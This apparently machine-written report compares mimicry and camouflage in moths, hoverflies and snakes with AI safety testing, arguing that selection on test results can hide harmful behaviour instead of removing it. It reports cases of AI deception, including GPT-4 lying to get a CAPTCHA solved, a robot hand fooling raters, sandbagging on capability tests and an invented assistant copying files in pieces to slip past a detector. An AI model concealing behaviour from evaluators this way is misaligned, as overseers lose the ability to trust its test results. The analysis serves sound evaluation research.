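# Mimicry, Camouflage and AI Safety Tests: When Selection Hides a Behaviour and When It Removes It

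## Tests as a form of selection

A safety test of an AI system is a procedure for finding out whether the system does something that its developers or the public would not want, such as leaking private data, helping a user build a weapon or misreporting its own work. Companies run such tests before release and act on the results. As *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes the practice, they decide whether to deploy a model, retrain it or withhold it. ("Model" means an AI model here and throughout, usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.)

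In biology, selection is a process that keeps some variants and discards others. Biologists have studied it for over a century in animals that predators hunt by sight. It can eliminate the prey that predators look for, but sometimes it only makes the prey harder to recognise. When a safety test finds a behaviour in an AI model, retraining may likewise remove the behaviour, or only the signs by which the test found it.

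### Variation, inheritance and selection

Variation means that the members of a population differ. In the peppered moth, *Biston betularia*, which flies at night and sits on bark by day, some individuals are white with black speckles, some are almost wholly black, and a few fall in between. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, cite genetic work that points to a single mutation as the source of the dark form. The mutation arose by chance, not because moths needed it, and was useful once coal smoke had darkened the trees of industrial Britain.

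Inheritance means that offspring resemble their parents in the trait that varies. In the peppered moth, one gene determines colour, and a single copy of its darkest version is enough to make a moth black. Without inheritance, selective survival does not change the next generation. Suppose birds ate every moth that had picked up soot from a dirty branch. The survivors would be clean, but because soot is not inherited, their young would be no cleaner than earlier generations.

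Selection is any process that keeps or multiplies some variants and discards others according to a measured or felt property. Birds select among peppered moths by eating some and leaving others. Over six years, the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 of these moths in a garden near Cambridge, at most a dozen a night. Four hours after sunrise, he checked which ones had gone. Of 342 dark moths, 100 were missing, compared with 963 of 4,522 pale ones. He assumed the missing moths had been eaten, and through binoculars he saw birds take about a quarter of them. Majerus died before he could publish, but Cook and colleagues analysed his counts. They estimated that the daily survival of dark moths was 91 per cent of that of pale ones, with a plausible range from 84 to 97 per cent. This disadvantage is modest, but it recurs every day of a moth's life. Among wild moths caught nearby, the dark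 share fell from 12 per cent in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007.

### How AI models pass through selection

Selection also acts on a language model at several stages, beginning with its training. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the training program shifts the weights so that outputs like the rewarded ones become more likely. The outputs vary, the reward selects among them, and the weights carry each change into the next round. Training strengthens or weakens pieces of the network's computation, whereas selection in the moth acted on whole animals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls such a piece a cognitive pattern and gives the example of a circuit that makes a system more likely to grab trash when trash is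 near. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit.

Developers also choose among training runs. They may train several versions on different mixtures of data, compare them, and start the next round from the best. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that heredity, variation and unequal reproduction are all present at this level, because a successor inherits weights, data or a training recipe from its parent, developers change something, and some lineages leave more descendants than others. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) adds that models with high benchmark scores attract more use in the market and therefore leave more descendants.

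The release decision is the bluntest of these stages. A model that fails stays in the laboratory or goes back for retraining, and a model that passes reaches the public. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares such choices by developers, customers and regulators to natural selection, and compares the training of one model to the growth of a single organism. Both count as selection here, because the definition requires only that a process keep some variants and drop others based on a property. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) had already argued that AI systems differ, that people copy some more than others, and that the most copied ones shape the later population.

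### Measuring and selecting

A test can measure a population without selecting from it. The usual rapid test for the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* detects histidine-rich protein 2, a protein the parasite makes. A survey that uses the test to count how many people carry the parasite leaves the parasites as they were. But if a clinic gives medicine only to people who test positive, the test selects for parasites that do not make the protein, because the drugs kill those that do.

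The World Health Organization adopted a test-and-treat policy for malaria in 2010. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* reports a survey of 12,572 people along the country's borders and estimates that tests for the protein HRP2 would miss 9.7 per cent of falciparum cases because the parasites lack the gene for it. The loss of the gene was not tracked over time, and selection is inferred from the recent spread of one particular deletion in every region sampled. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found that some parasites already lacked the gene before the tests were in wide use.

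An AI test, too, is a form of selection only if people act on the score. An evaluator who just records the score is measuring the model. If a developer responds by retraining the model on its failures, abandoning the training run or delaying the release, the test selects, even if its questions stay the same. Strictly speaking, a held-out test is one whose results nobody uses to train or choose the systems it measures. Developers often use the phrase more loosely, for a test that they keep out of training but consult before release. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this looser kind as a further round of selection on top of the reward, which seems right, since a model that fails the test may never be released. If nobody acts on a test's results, it puts no pressure on the models, but it doesn't protect anyone either.

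### Mimicry and crypsis

Of the many ways animals escape predators' selection, two matter most for this report. The British naturalist Henry Walter Bates went to the Amazon in 1848 and stayed for 11 years. According to Scientific American's *Masters of Disguise*, he noticed that harmless butterflies related to the European cabbage white had the reds and yellows of a different, apparently toxic group. He reasoned that predators left the harmless ones alone because of the resemblance. Biologists now use the term Batesian mimicry when a harmless species gains protection by resembling a harmful one. They call the harmful species the "model", but this report calls it the "defended species" to avoid confusion with AI models.

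Hoverflies, the familiar European case, have yellow and black stripes like a wasp's but no sting. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) describes an experiment that Mostler published in 1935, using laboratory-reared birds that had never met a stinging insect. At first the birds eagerly attacked wasps, bees and their mimics. After an encounter with a wasp, they also refused fairly crude imitations. The mimic's protection therefore comes from what the bird has learned about the wasp. This protection requires three parties: the defended species, the mimic, and the receiver, who acts on the signal.

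Crypsis, the other escape, means avoiding detection, for example by matching the background. The standard example is a pale moth on lichen-covered bark. In *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value of peppered moth camouflage*, Walton and Stevens (2018) tested whether such moths are hard for birds to see, since birds' eyesight differs from ours and extends into the ultraviolet. They measured the mismatch between moth and background on a scale where a value near 1 means a bird could hardly tell them apart. Against lichen, pale moths scored 1.8 for lightness and dark moths scored 6.6. The researchers then pinned artificial moths with paper wings and pastry bodies to lichen-covered trunks. After 48 hours, an estimated 64 per cent of the pale ones and 43 per cent of the dark ones had survived.

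A bird sees a hoverfly but misidentifies it, whereas it never notices the moth. Some cases fall between the two. A bird may notice a caterpillar that looks like a twig and still take it for a twig. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* calls this masquerade and distinguishes it from crypsis.

Safety tests reverse the roles in hoverfly mimicry. Birds avoid harmful insects, so a harmless hoverfly benefits from resembling one. In a safety test, the harmful model is the one that benefits from mimicry, because evaluators keep models that appear harmless. Biologists call this aggressive mimicry when a predator or parasite resembles something innocent. In both cases, the mimic benefits from looking like whatever the receiver leaves alone. Crypsis applies to safety tests more directly, since a harmful action that looks like a routine line in a long activity log may never be examined closely.

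### Elimination and concealment

Selection against a behaviour can lead to elimination, where the behaviour disappears, or concealment, where the behaviour persists and only its detectable signs disappear.

An invented example shows why a test score cannot distinguish a hidden behaviour from a removed one. A company finds that its coding assistant sometimes copies customers' private files to an outside server. It gives the assistant 200 test tasks, and a detector program that scans the activity log for suspicious transfers flags 40 of the tasks. The company retrains the assistant, penalising every flagged task. When it repeats the test, the detector flags none.

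| | Flagged in 200 test tasks | Files really copied in 200 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 40 | 40 |
| After retraining, if elimination | 0 | 0 |
| After retraining, if concealment | 0 | 40 |

In the last row, the assistant may still copy files during the test, but in small pieces that the detector does not recognise. Or it may copy nothing during the test and carry on elsewhere. Either way, the company gets the same perfect score as it would if the behaviour had been eliminated. To learn more, it needs the right-hand column, but it ran the test because it did not have that column. The behaviour can also be partly eliminated and partly hidden, with the real figure at 5 or 20.

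Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, describes the gap as one between the criterion a test states (no flagged transfers) and the one it is meant to serve (no stolen files). Selection acts on the stated criterion, so more selection does not necessarily help. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, mathematically analyse a population of agents that generate variants of themselves, score them and keep the best. If the scoring target is wrong, generating more variants only moves the population faster towards the wrong behaviour, while measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

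The peppered moth shows selection removing one trait and hiding another. Birds nearly eliminated dark wings around Cambridge because they used dark colour to find the moths. The remaining moths are still edible, since birds did not use edibility itself as a sign, and they are harder to see on the bark.

How a developer uses a failed test also matters. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer with many ideas for training, one in ten of which yields an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. Take 100 models. If the developer discards every failure, 9 of the 10 aligned models remain, along with 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so half of those left are aligned. Suppose instead that the developer builds the test into training as a penalty, and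 that a small change is enough to make any failing model pass. Then probably all 100 pass and still only 10 are aligned.

The 50 per cent figure depends on generous assumptions. If one model in a hundred is aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, discarding the failures raises the aligned share to about 2 per cent, as the same essay acknowledges. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to a clean division between tests for training and tests for checking, because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough indicators of alignment. It argues that some of these are better used in training and others kept for checking.

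### Concealment without intention

Selection can produce camouflage without any intent to hide. Birds ate the conspicuous moths, the rest had offspring, and the population came to match the bark. The selector need not want the result either. Rice farmers pull up the weeds they recognise, and over the generations this has left them with a barnyard grass that looks much like rice. Ferrara starts from camouflaged prey that need not know they are hiding and applies the lesson to AI: "The training process is the selection process; concealment is what survives."

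For example, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people, who watched through a fixed camera, to approve the better of two attempts. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the hand came to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. People approved, and training strengthened the movement. The system had no awareness of a human judge, and neither did the self-copying computer programs that came to "play dead" in a test devised by the computer scientist Charles Ofria.

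Reasoned concealment is a different process, in which a model works out that it is being tested, considers what a given answer would lead to, and decides to hide something. Part of that ability was visible by 2023. Park and colleagues describe how GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Its evaluators had given it hints at other points but had not suggested the lie. The other part is evaluation awareness, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. It also describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would bring restrictions.

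People can also build concealment in deliberately. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cut the car's pollution during them. Ferrara defines such a "defeat device" purely by its function, as something that distinguishes a test from ordinary use, changes behaviour without disclosing the change, and makes the test result better than the reality. The definition therefore covers switches that emerge from training as well as those people install. Ferrara's working hypothesis is that current models have acquired such switches through training alone. The claim remains a hypothesis because, in one of the main experiments behind it, the behaviour varied a good deal with the wording of the prompt.

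Whether concealment comes from selection or from a model's own reasoning matters when the test changes. A hoverfly cannot change its stripes when a bird learns to look at wings instead, and a habit that training has tied to one feature of a test no longer hides anything once that feature is gone. A model that reasons about tests can adapt to a new one. Before the test changes, however, the two cases may be indistinguishable. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. The two processes can also occur together. If recognising a test helps a model score well, selection can strengthen that recognition, and may then produce a system that hides things on purpose even though selection itself has no intentions.

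## Batesian mimicry: how good a copy has to be

Some hoverflies look so much like wasps that people mistake them at close range. Others have the stripes but the wrong antennae, wing shape and way of flying. Mostler's birds refused crude copies too. How close a copy has to be depends on how often the bird meets each kind of insect and what it loses by guessing wrong. Biologists work this out with signal detection theory, the mathematics of choosing between two possibilities when the evidence could fit either. *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory* (Smyth, Pearce and Oaten, 1975) applied it to mimics, and models by Getty (1985) and Johnstone (2002) build on it.

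### A threshold on appearance

Suppose a bird can place every striped insect on a single scale, $x$, that runs from wasp-like to fly-like. Wasps differ from one another, so do flies, and the bird's eyesight adds error, so in the middle of the scale an insect could be either. Let $p$ be the share of mimics among the striped insects and $b$ the gain from eating one. The remaining share, $1-p$, are wasps, and attacking one costs $c$. Write $f_M(x)$ for how frequently mimics have the appearance $x$, and $f_D(x)$ for how frequently the defended species has it. Attacking then pays on average when

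$$p\,f_M(x)\,b > (1-p)\,f_D(x)\,c$$

or, rearranged, when

$$\frac{f_M(x)}{f_D(x)} > \frac{(1-p)\,c}{p\,b}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this appearance is among mimics than among wasps. The right side depends only on the numbers of each insect and on the stakes. Lynn (2005) describes the decision as a threshold that the predator sets along the range of appearances. A run of good and bad meals can bring the bird close to the best threshold without any arithmetic.

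If both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the threshold has a simple form. Put the average wasp at 0 and the average mimic at $d$, and let both vary with a standard deviation of 1, so that $d$ measures how poor the copy is. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{dx - d^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $d$ gives the rule that the bird should attack when

$$x > \frac{d}{2} - \frac{K}{d}, \qquad K = \ln\frac{b\,p}{c\,(1-p)}.$$

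*Inaccurate mimicry and predator ecology* (Reinhold and Engqvist, 2004) takes $K$ from Johnstone's model and calls it the incentive to attack. When $K$ is zero, the bird's threshold for attacking lies halfway between the average wasp and the average fly that mimics it. Painful stings or plentiful wasps make $K$ negative and move the threshold towards the flies, so the bird attacks only insects that look very unlike a wasp.

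The table shows this for an invented case in which half the striped insects are mimics and the bird always uses the best threshold.

| Distance of the copy from the wasp ($d$) | Mimics attacked if a sting costs two meals | Mimics attacked if a sting costs ten meals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 90% | 77% |
| 2 | 74% | 44% |
| 1 | 42% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 13% | under 0.01% |

A fly that copies the painful wasp at distance 2 is about as safe as one that copies the milder wasp at distance 1. Once a copy is close enough, improving it further also adds little protection. For mimics of the painful wasp, moving from distance 3 to 2 saves 33 in every hundred from attack, but moving from 1 to 0.5 saves only 4, because only 4 are left to save. Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, found the same in a more general model. Past a certain resemblance, there is little or no further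 selection for accuracy if the defended species is harmful to attack, or if the mimic is rare or has little food value.

The rule applies to more than birds judging striped prey. A host bird that may have another bird's egg in its nest faces the same choice. *From Cues to Signals* describes mimicry of poisonous prey among digital organisms.

### The evaluator's threshold

In a safety test, the evaluator is like the bird, and flagging a case is like attacking an insect. Harmful cases correspond to hoverflies and benign cases to wasps, so a false alarm is like being stung.

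Suppose a test gives every case a suspicion score. Benign cases average 0 and harmful ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and missing a harmful case costs as much as 20 false alarms. If 1 per cent of cases are harmful, the evaluator should flag a case when the likelihood ratio of harmful to benign exceeds

$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.01 \times 20} = 4.95,$$

which puts the threshold at $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4.95$, or about 1.80. The true positive rate is then 58 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of cases are harmful, the required ratio rises to 49.95 and the threshold to about 2.96, and the true positive rate drops to 17 per cent.

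| Per 100,000 cases | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 1.80 | 2.96 |
| Harmful cases caught | 579 of 1,000 | 17 of 100 |
| False alarms | about 3,560 | about 156 |
| Total cost, counted in false alarms | about 12,000 | about 1,800 |
| Cost with no test at all | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The test separates the two groups equally well in both columns, but when harmful cases are very rare, most cases with a fairly high score are benign ones that scored high by chance. The evaluator therefore has to flag only extreme scores, which most harmful cases don't reach. Keeping the threshold at 1.80 would catch 58 of the 100 harmful cases in the right-hand column, but the roughly 3,600 false alarms would make the cost more than twice that of not testing. Even at the best threshold, testing reduces the cost by only about 9 per cent.

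Greater harm can offset rarity. If the behaviour is ten times rarer but a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the threshold returns to 1.80. Rarity therefore protects a behaviour in this way only if its harm has not grown in proportion, and for a potential catastrophe it may be right to accept thousands of false alarms.

Evaluators seldom know the base rate, though, and a wrong guess puts the threshold in the wrong place. An evaluator who assumes 0.1 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent will set the threshold at 2.96 and miss 830 of the 1,000 harmful cases. The total loss from errors is then about 40 per cent higher than it would be with the threshold for the true rate. Worse, the test finds few cases, which makes the low guess look right.

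### When mimics become common

A mimic's success depends on how common it is, which biologists call frequency dependence. As mimics multiply, they weaken the signal that protects them. Suppose a wasp's sting does a bird as much harm as ten meals do good, and the mimic is at distance 2 from the wasp. The bird's best policy is then to attack 11 per cent of mimics when they make up a tenth of the striped insects, 44 per cent when they make up half, and 83 per cent when they make up nine tenths. Over the same range, the share of wasps it attacks rises from under 0.1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

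In the southeastern United States, the harmless scarlet kingsnake has coloured rings like those of the venomous coral snake. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, review studies that found that kingsnakes resemble coral snakes more closely where coral snakes are scarcer. Where coral snakes are common, a rough likeness is enough. Some female damselflies escape harassment by resembling males, and their resemblance is also closer where there are more of them relative to males.

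Real predators can also taste prey before deciding whether to eat it, which the threshold rule leaves out. He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022), in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, put out 4,800 mealworms on coloured squares in parks in Nanning, China, and Kyoto, Japan. One colour marked ordinary mealworms. The other marked a mix of mealworms containing bitter quinine and mimics containing only water. The researchers then counted the mealworms that wild birds had bitten and left. Birds did this most often when mimics made up 40 or 60 per cent of the mix, where colour was the least reliable guide to taste. Each city had only one park for each proportion, so a difference between parks could be mistaken for an effect of the proportion. The agreement between the two cities makes this less likely. But as a share of the mealworms that birds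 attacked, rejections in Nanning did not peak in the middle and fell as mimics became more common.

The ratio of mimics to defended prey may also matter less than the simple rule implies. Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, simulated predators that learn, forget, and compare striped prey with other available food. When other food was plentiful, extra mimics did not increase the risk to the defended species, because the predators stopped eating anything striped. The risk depended on the absolute number of defended prey, not on their share. So the ratio should matter most where other food is scarce.

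### Why poor copies persist

Rough copies are common, even though one would expect selection to keep improving a copy if a better one is even slightly safer. Kikuchi and Pfennig count 11 explanations for this, some of which can be true at the same time.

One explanation is that the copies look poor only to human eyes. In a 1993 experiment that Kikuchi and Pfennig recount, Dittrich and colleagues trained pigeons to avoid pictures of wasps and peck at pictures of hoverflies. A fly with a measured similarity to wasps of only 50 per cent had full protection. But photographs reproduce colour for human vision, and the birds may have lacked information that a live insect would have given them.

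Under relaxed selection, the explanation that follows from the threshold rule, predators stop penalising the remaining differences because the extra meals are not worth the risk of a sting. Kikuchi and Pfennig judge it the best supported of the 11 explanations. In the bell-curve model, however, the advantage of a closer copy gets very small but never reaches zero, and a very small advantage can still add up over many generations. A poor copy is stable only if something counteracts that advantage, even weakly. Random mutation could be enough, or a slight disadvantage of the better pattern. So relaxed selection has to be combined with some of the constraints or trade-offs usually presented as rival explanations.

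Limits on what predators perceive or know can have the same effect. Chittka and Osorio point out that fine distinctions take time, so a bird in a hurry may do best with a "safety first" policy of avoiding anything that looks roughly like a wasp. A bird may also sort prey into categories. Pigeons that had learned the shape of one oak leaf treated other oak leaves the same way, but still distinguished them from the leaves of other trees. If "striped insect" is such a category, a fly needs only stripes to belong to it. More generally, *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2017) treats perception as something that uses an animal's resources. The animal must not mistake a tiger for a bush, but it can save effort by treating tigers and lions alike.

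An inexperienced predator may also see the difference between two kinds of prey without knowing which is safe, as Lynn points out. Sherratt and Peet-Paré (2017), in *The perfection of mimicry*, add that a predator may stop sampling poor mimics while it is still learning, and so never find out that they are edible.

McLean and Herberstein (2021), in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, tested this idea on Australian spiders and insects that imitate ants. They filmed 160 walking paths of ants, mimics and other small animals, and trained a statistical classifier to separate ants from prey. When trained on examples of all three groups, it classified 74 per cent of the mimics' paths as prey. When trained without mimics, like a predator that had never attacked one, it classified 56 per cent as prey. It also mistook fewer ants for prey, 3 per cent instead of 47. The researchers then simulated a predator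 that learned only from its own attacks. It came to attack over 70 per cent of the mimics when they made up a third of all prey, and 58 per cent when they made up a twentieth. Rarity therefore helps a mimic both by making an attack on an antlike animal less likely to yield prey and by leaving the predator few examples to learn from. A detector of rare AI behaviour also has few examples to learn from.

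Constraints are limits on what the mimic can produce. For example, a population may lack the genetic variants for a better copy. Kikuchi and Pfennig doubt that constraints explain much in general, because strong selection overcomes most of them given enough time. Their doubt rests more on principle than on data, since few studies have looked at how mimics make their patterns.

In a trade-off, a better copy leaves the animal worse off in some other way. Many predators avoid ants, but some specialise in eating them, and a spider that passes perfectly for an ant attracts the specialists. Pekár and colleagues found that spiders that mimic ants well also seem to be slower to escape, though Kikuchi and Pfennig note that the work covers only a few species. A mimic may also have to compromise between several species it could copy. Sherratt's model predicts that a mimic that lives alongside different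 wasps in different parts of its range should look like something in between, but closer to the milder wasp, since even a vague likeness to a very nasty one is enough protection. In a review of hoverflies, Gilbert (2005) concluded that this was the only recent theory that accounted for all the facts. The largest comparison of hoverflies has since produced evidence against it, which the next part of this section describes.

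Johnstone's explanation applies only when $K$ is positive, meaning that mimics are so common or wasps so mild that a bird does best to attack any insect it cannot identify as wasp or mimic. It then attacks all perfect copies. With $K = 0.5$, the bird attacks 84 per cent of mimics when the typical copy is at distance 1, because it leaves the most wasp-like ones alone, and 95 per cent at distance 3. Mimics as a group are safest at distance 1. Each mimic would still gain by being slightly more wasp-like than its neighbours, but this would harm the neighbours. If they are relatives, the harm also falls on copies of its own genes, which can stop the mimicry from improving.

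Reinhold and Engqvist object that predators move to areas where copies are rough, because rough copies are easier to pick out and so make for better hunting. This cancels some of the benefit of imperfect mimicry. When they added this movement to Johnstone's model, it still produced imperfect mimicry, but the copies were closer. The field evidence is a bigger problem for the theory, which predicts the roughest copies where the defended species is rare. Kingsnakes are the closest copies in those areas.

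Sun and Ke, in *Predator decision‐making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems*, also find a benefit to the group. In their population model, an intermediate likeness keeps predator and prey populations steadier and allows mimics to be more abundant. That may explain which mimicry systems last, but not why selection among individuals would stop short of a perfect copy.

### Hoverfly bodies and electric shocks

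Penney, Hassall and colleagues (2012), in *A comparative analysis of the evolution of imperfect mimicry*, compared several of these explanations using 38 species of hoverfly. They photographed ten specimens of each species and of ten species of wasp and bee. Twenty-one volunteers rated how closely each fly resembled a wasp, a honeybee and a bumblebee on a scale from 1 to 10. Separately, the researchers calculated how much the flies differed from their possible targets in measurements such as antenna length, wing length and colour. The two scores agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none), and trained pigeons had ranked hoverflies in much the same way. This makes it hard to attribute the poor copies to human eyesight.

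None of the 38 species lay between two different defended species, which is where they would be if Gilbert's favoured theory were right. The researchers also combined 11 field surveys of hoverfly numbers and did not find that good mimics are rarer, which is a common belief and fits Johnstone's account. Larger flies were better copies, with a correlation between body size and accuracy of 0.68 for the volunteers' ratings and 0.63 for the measurements. The link held after the researchers allowed for the similarity of related species.

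The threshold rule easily explains this. A large fly is a bigger meal, so $b$ is higher, the bird is readier to attack, and the fly needs a closer likeness to be safe. A small fly is hardly worth the risk, so a rougher likeness is enough. But the study compared living species and did not measure attacks. Wasps and bees tend to be larger than hoverflies. If birds use size to tell them apart, good stripes might not help small flies, which would produce the same pattern. Penney and colleagues also could not rule out constraints.

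In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (the "model" is the defended species), Pike and Burman (2023) varied the penalty for attacking defended prey while keeping the prey the same. The predators were 30 staff and students at the University of Lincoln, and the prey were small rectangles of blue and yellow pixels on a screen. In the defended species, each pixel had an even chance of being blue. Among the mimics, the chance ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, so some were near-perfect copies and others were plainly too blue or too yellow. After studying 36 labelled examples of each type, participants saw 30 rectangles one at a time and chose whether to attack or skip each one. Attacking a mimic won a point. Attacking a defended rectangle lost a point and set off a wristband, which gave half the participants a vibration and the other half an electric shock about as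 strong as the static from a car door.

Players who risked a shock let less accurate mimics escape than players in the vibration group did. The share of blue pixels in the escaped mimics was further from one half in the shock group, by 0.056, where the largest intended deviation was 0.3. Players in the shock group also hesitated longer before attacking the rectangles that looked most like the defended species.

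The researchers expected the shock to make players avoid the defended rectangles more reliably, but both groups avoided them about equally, at 93 per cent overall. The result for mimics does support relaxed selection, for which the evidence from animal studies had been unclear. In an earlier experiment with great tits, mimics of a more bitter prey survived slightly better, but the difference could have been chance. A study of salamanders found no link between how poisonous the defended species was and how accurate its mimics were. Pike and Burman suggest that the penalties in such studies were too mild. Their own experiment measured how a receiver treats rough copies, but the mimics did not breed, so it is only an inference that selection would leave the copies rough.

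### Where improvement stops

On this account, selection improves a copy only until the receiver stops acting on the differences that remain. Those differences can persist either because the receiver cannot perceive them or because it perceives them but finds it too risky to act on them.

The kingsnake mimics the coral snake's rings but not their order. The coral snake's rings run yellow, red, yellow, black, and the kingsnake's run yellow, black, red, black. According to Kikuchi and Pfennig, predators select strongly on the proportion of red to black but probably not on the order of the rings. The difference in order has therefore persisted through generations of predation, and a person who knows it can tell the two snakes apart at once.

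If the same holds for safety tests, selection against a detector will make harmful AI models resemble benign ones in the features the detector measures, and only as closely as they need to pass its threshold. Other differences may survive, and a detector that measures those could still find the behaviour. A stricter evaluator, who flags models on weaker evidence, catches more of the harmful models that exist now. But if developers keep selecting on the result, the harmful models that still pass will be closer copies of benign ones, just as kingsnakes are closer copies of coral snakes where coral snakes are scarce.

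## Crypsis: hiding from predators that learn what to look for

The threshold rule applies once a bird is looking at an insect. A camouflaged moth escapes earlier, before the bird notices it. Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, explain the difference by how animals perceive objects. Animals separate objects from their background by grouping the parts of a scene that lie close together, look alike or move together. Crypsis prevents this grouping, so the predator perceives no object. Mimicry works later, when the predator has perceived an object and mistakes it for something else.

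Masquerade, such as a caterpillar's resemblance to a twig, also depends on what the predator has learned. In an experiment that Rubin and Kawahara recount, researchers put twig-like caterpillars on a blank background, where they could not blend in. Chicks that had encountered twigs before approached the caterpillars more slowly and handled them more cautiously than chicks that had not.

One trait can reduce both detection and attack. Some beetles carry a coat of debris, and *Passive debris cloaking in beetles provides non-visual camouflage against predatory ants* reports that ants detected these beetles less often than uncoated species and were less likely to attack the ones they did detect. But warning colours work only if a predator sees them, so a mimic that copies them may have to give up some camouflage. In *Detectability of a poison frog and its Batesian mimic*, McEwen, Yeager and colleagues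 (2024) expected a harmless Ecuadorian frog to be harder to spot than the poisonous frog it copies, since it has more to lose from being found, but it was easier to spot from above.

### Misread and unread outputs

An evaluator can likewise read a harmful output and judge it harmless, or never examine it. Suppose an assistant produces a million outputs in a month, 100 of them harmful. A keyword search picks out some outputs for a human reviewer, including 30 of the harmful ones, and the reviewer recognises 24. The reviewer misread six and never saw the other 70. A perfect reviewer would catch only six more.

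The unread cases are also harder to count. A second reviewer can find the six mistakes by rechecking the first reviewer's verdicts. Someone looking for the 70 has to read outputs that the search did not return, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would contain, on average, fewer than one harmful case.

### One background or several

The simplest form of crypsis is background matching, in which an animal shares the colours, brightness and pattern of its background. Most animals are seen against more than one background and cannot change colour to suit each. They can specialise, matching one background closely and standing out on the rest, or compromise and match several roughly.

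In *Optimization of cryptic coloration in heterogeneous habitats*, Merilaita, Tuomi and Jormalainen (1999) worked out which is better in a model with two backgrounds. The prey's chance of escaping detection depends on how well it matches each background, how often it is there, and how likely it is to meet a predator there. More danger on one background favours a closer match to it. The best colouring also depends on how much improving the match to one background worsens the match to the other. The invented figures below show why, for prey that spends half its time on each of two equally dangerous backgrounds.

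| Chance of escaping detection | Specialist on its own background | Specialist on the other | Specialist's average | Compromise on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar backgrounds | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| Very different backgrounds | 90% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

An intermediate colour matches two backgrounds fairly well if they are similar, but matches neither if they are very different. *Optimal background matching camouflage* points out that grey, for example, is poor camouflage among black and white patches.

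In that model the predators' behaviour is fixed. Houston, Stevens and Cuthill (2007), in *Animal camouflage*, let predators choose how long to hunt in each of two kinds of patch. When moving between patches took little time, the prey did best with a compromise that partly matched both kinds, because predators could leave the patches where a specialist was well hidden and hunt it where it was easy to see. When travel took a hundred times as long, predators stayed to search the patches they had reached, and specialising was better. If one kind of patch held ten times as many prey, the prey did best to match that kind almost perfectly. The predators then hunted only in the other kind, so an observer would find the best camouflage where there was no predation.

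*Varying benefits of generalist and specialist camouflage* (Hughes, Briolat and colleagues, 2023) tested the two strategies in an online game played over 3,000 times. Players had 15 seconds to find a moth-shaped target in a photograph of leaves, bark, sand or some other surface. With two backgrounds, compromise targets had 28 per cent lower odds of surviving the full 15 seconds than specialists. But they survived slightly better in the first second and a half, because players quickly found the specialists that were on the wrong background. A second game used four backgrounds, so specialists were on the wrong one more often, and the two strategies did equally well.

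The size of the patches matters too. In *Generalist camouflage can be more successful than microhabitat specialisation in natural environments* (Briolat, Arenas and colleagues, 2021), volunteers walked through farmland and woodland looking for painted model hares. Models painted the average colour of the scene were harder to find than models that matched grass, bramble, bracken or leaf litter. A hare is much larger than most patches of bracken or leaf litter, so each model nearly always had several kinds of vegetation around it.

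The background of a harmful AI output is the ordinary output around it, which varies with the work. A file transfer that goes unnoticed in a programmer's log would stand out in a conversation about recipes. If the results of the moth game carry over, a quick scan of everything will mostly catch outputs that are out of place, while those that closely fit one kind of work will go undetected even in a long search. None of these studies tested this on text.

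### Search images

Unlike the predator described so far, real predators learn. In 1960 the ecologist Luuk Tinbergen proposed that a bird becomes better at seeing a kind of prey after finding it several times in a row. He called this a search image. He had noticed that small birds in pine woods ate fewer of a given insect than chance would predict when it was scarce, and more when it was common. Kamil and Bond (2001) explain in *The Evolution of Virtual Ecology* that these observations did not prove that birds form search images, because birds that simply return to places where they have fed well could produce the same pattern.

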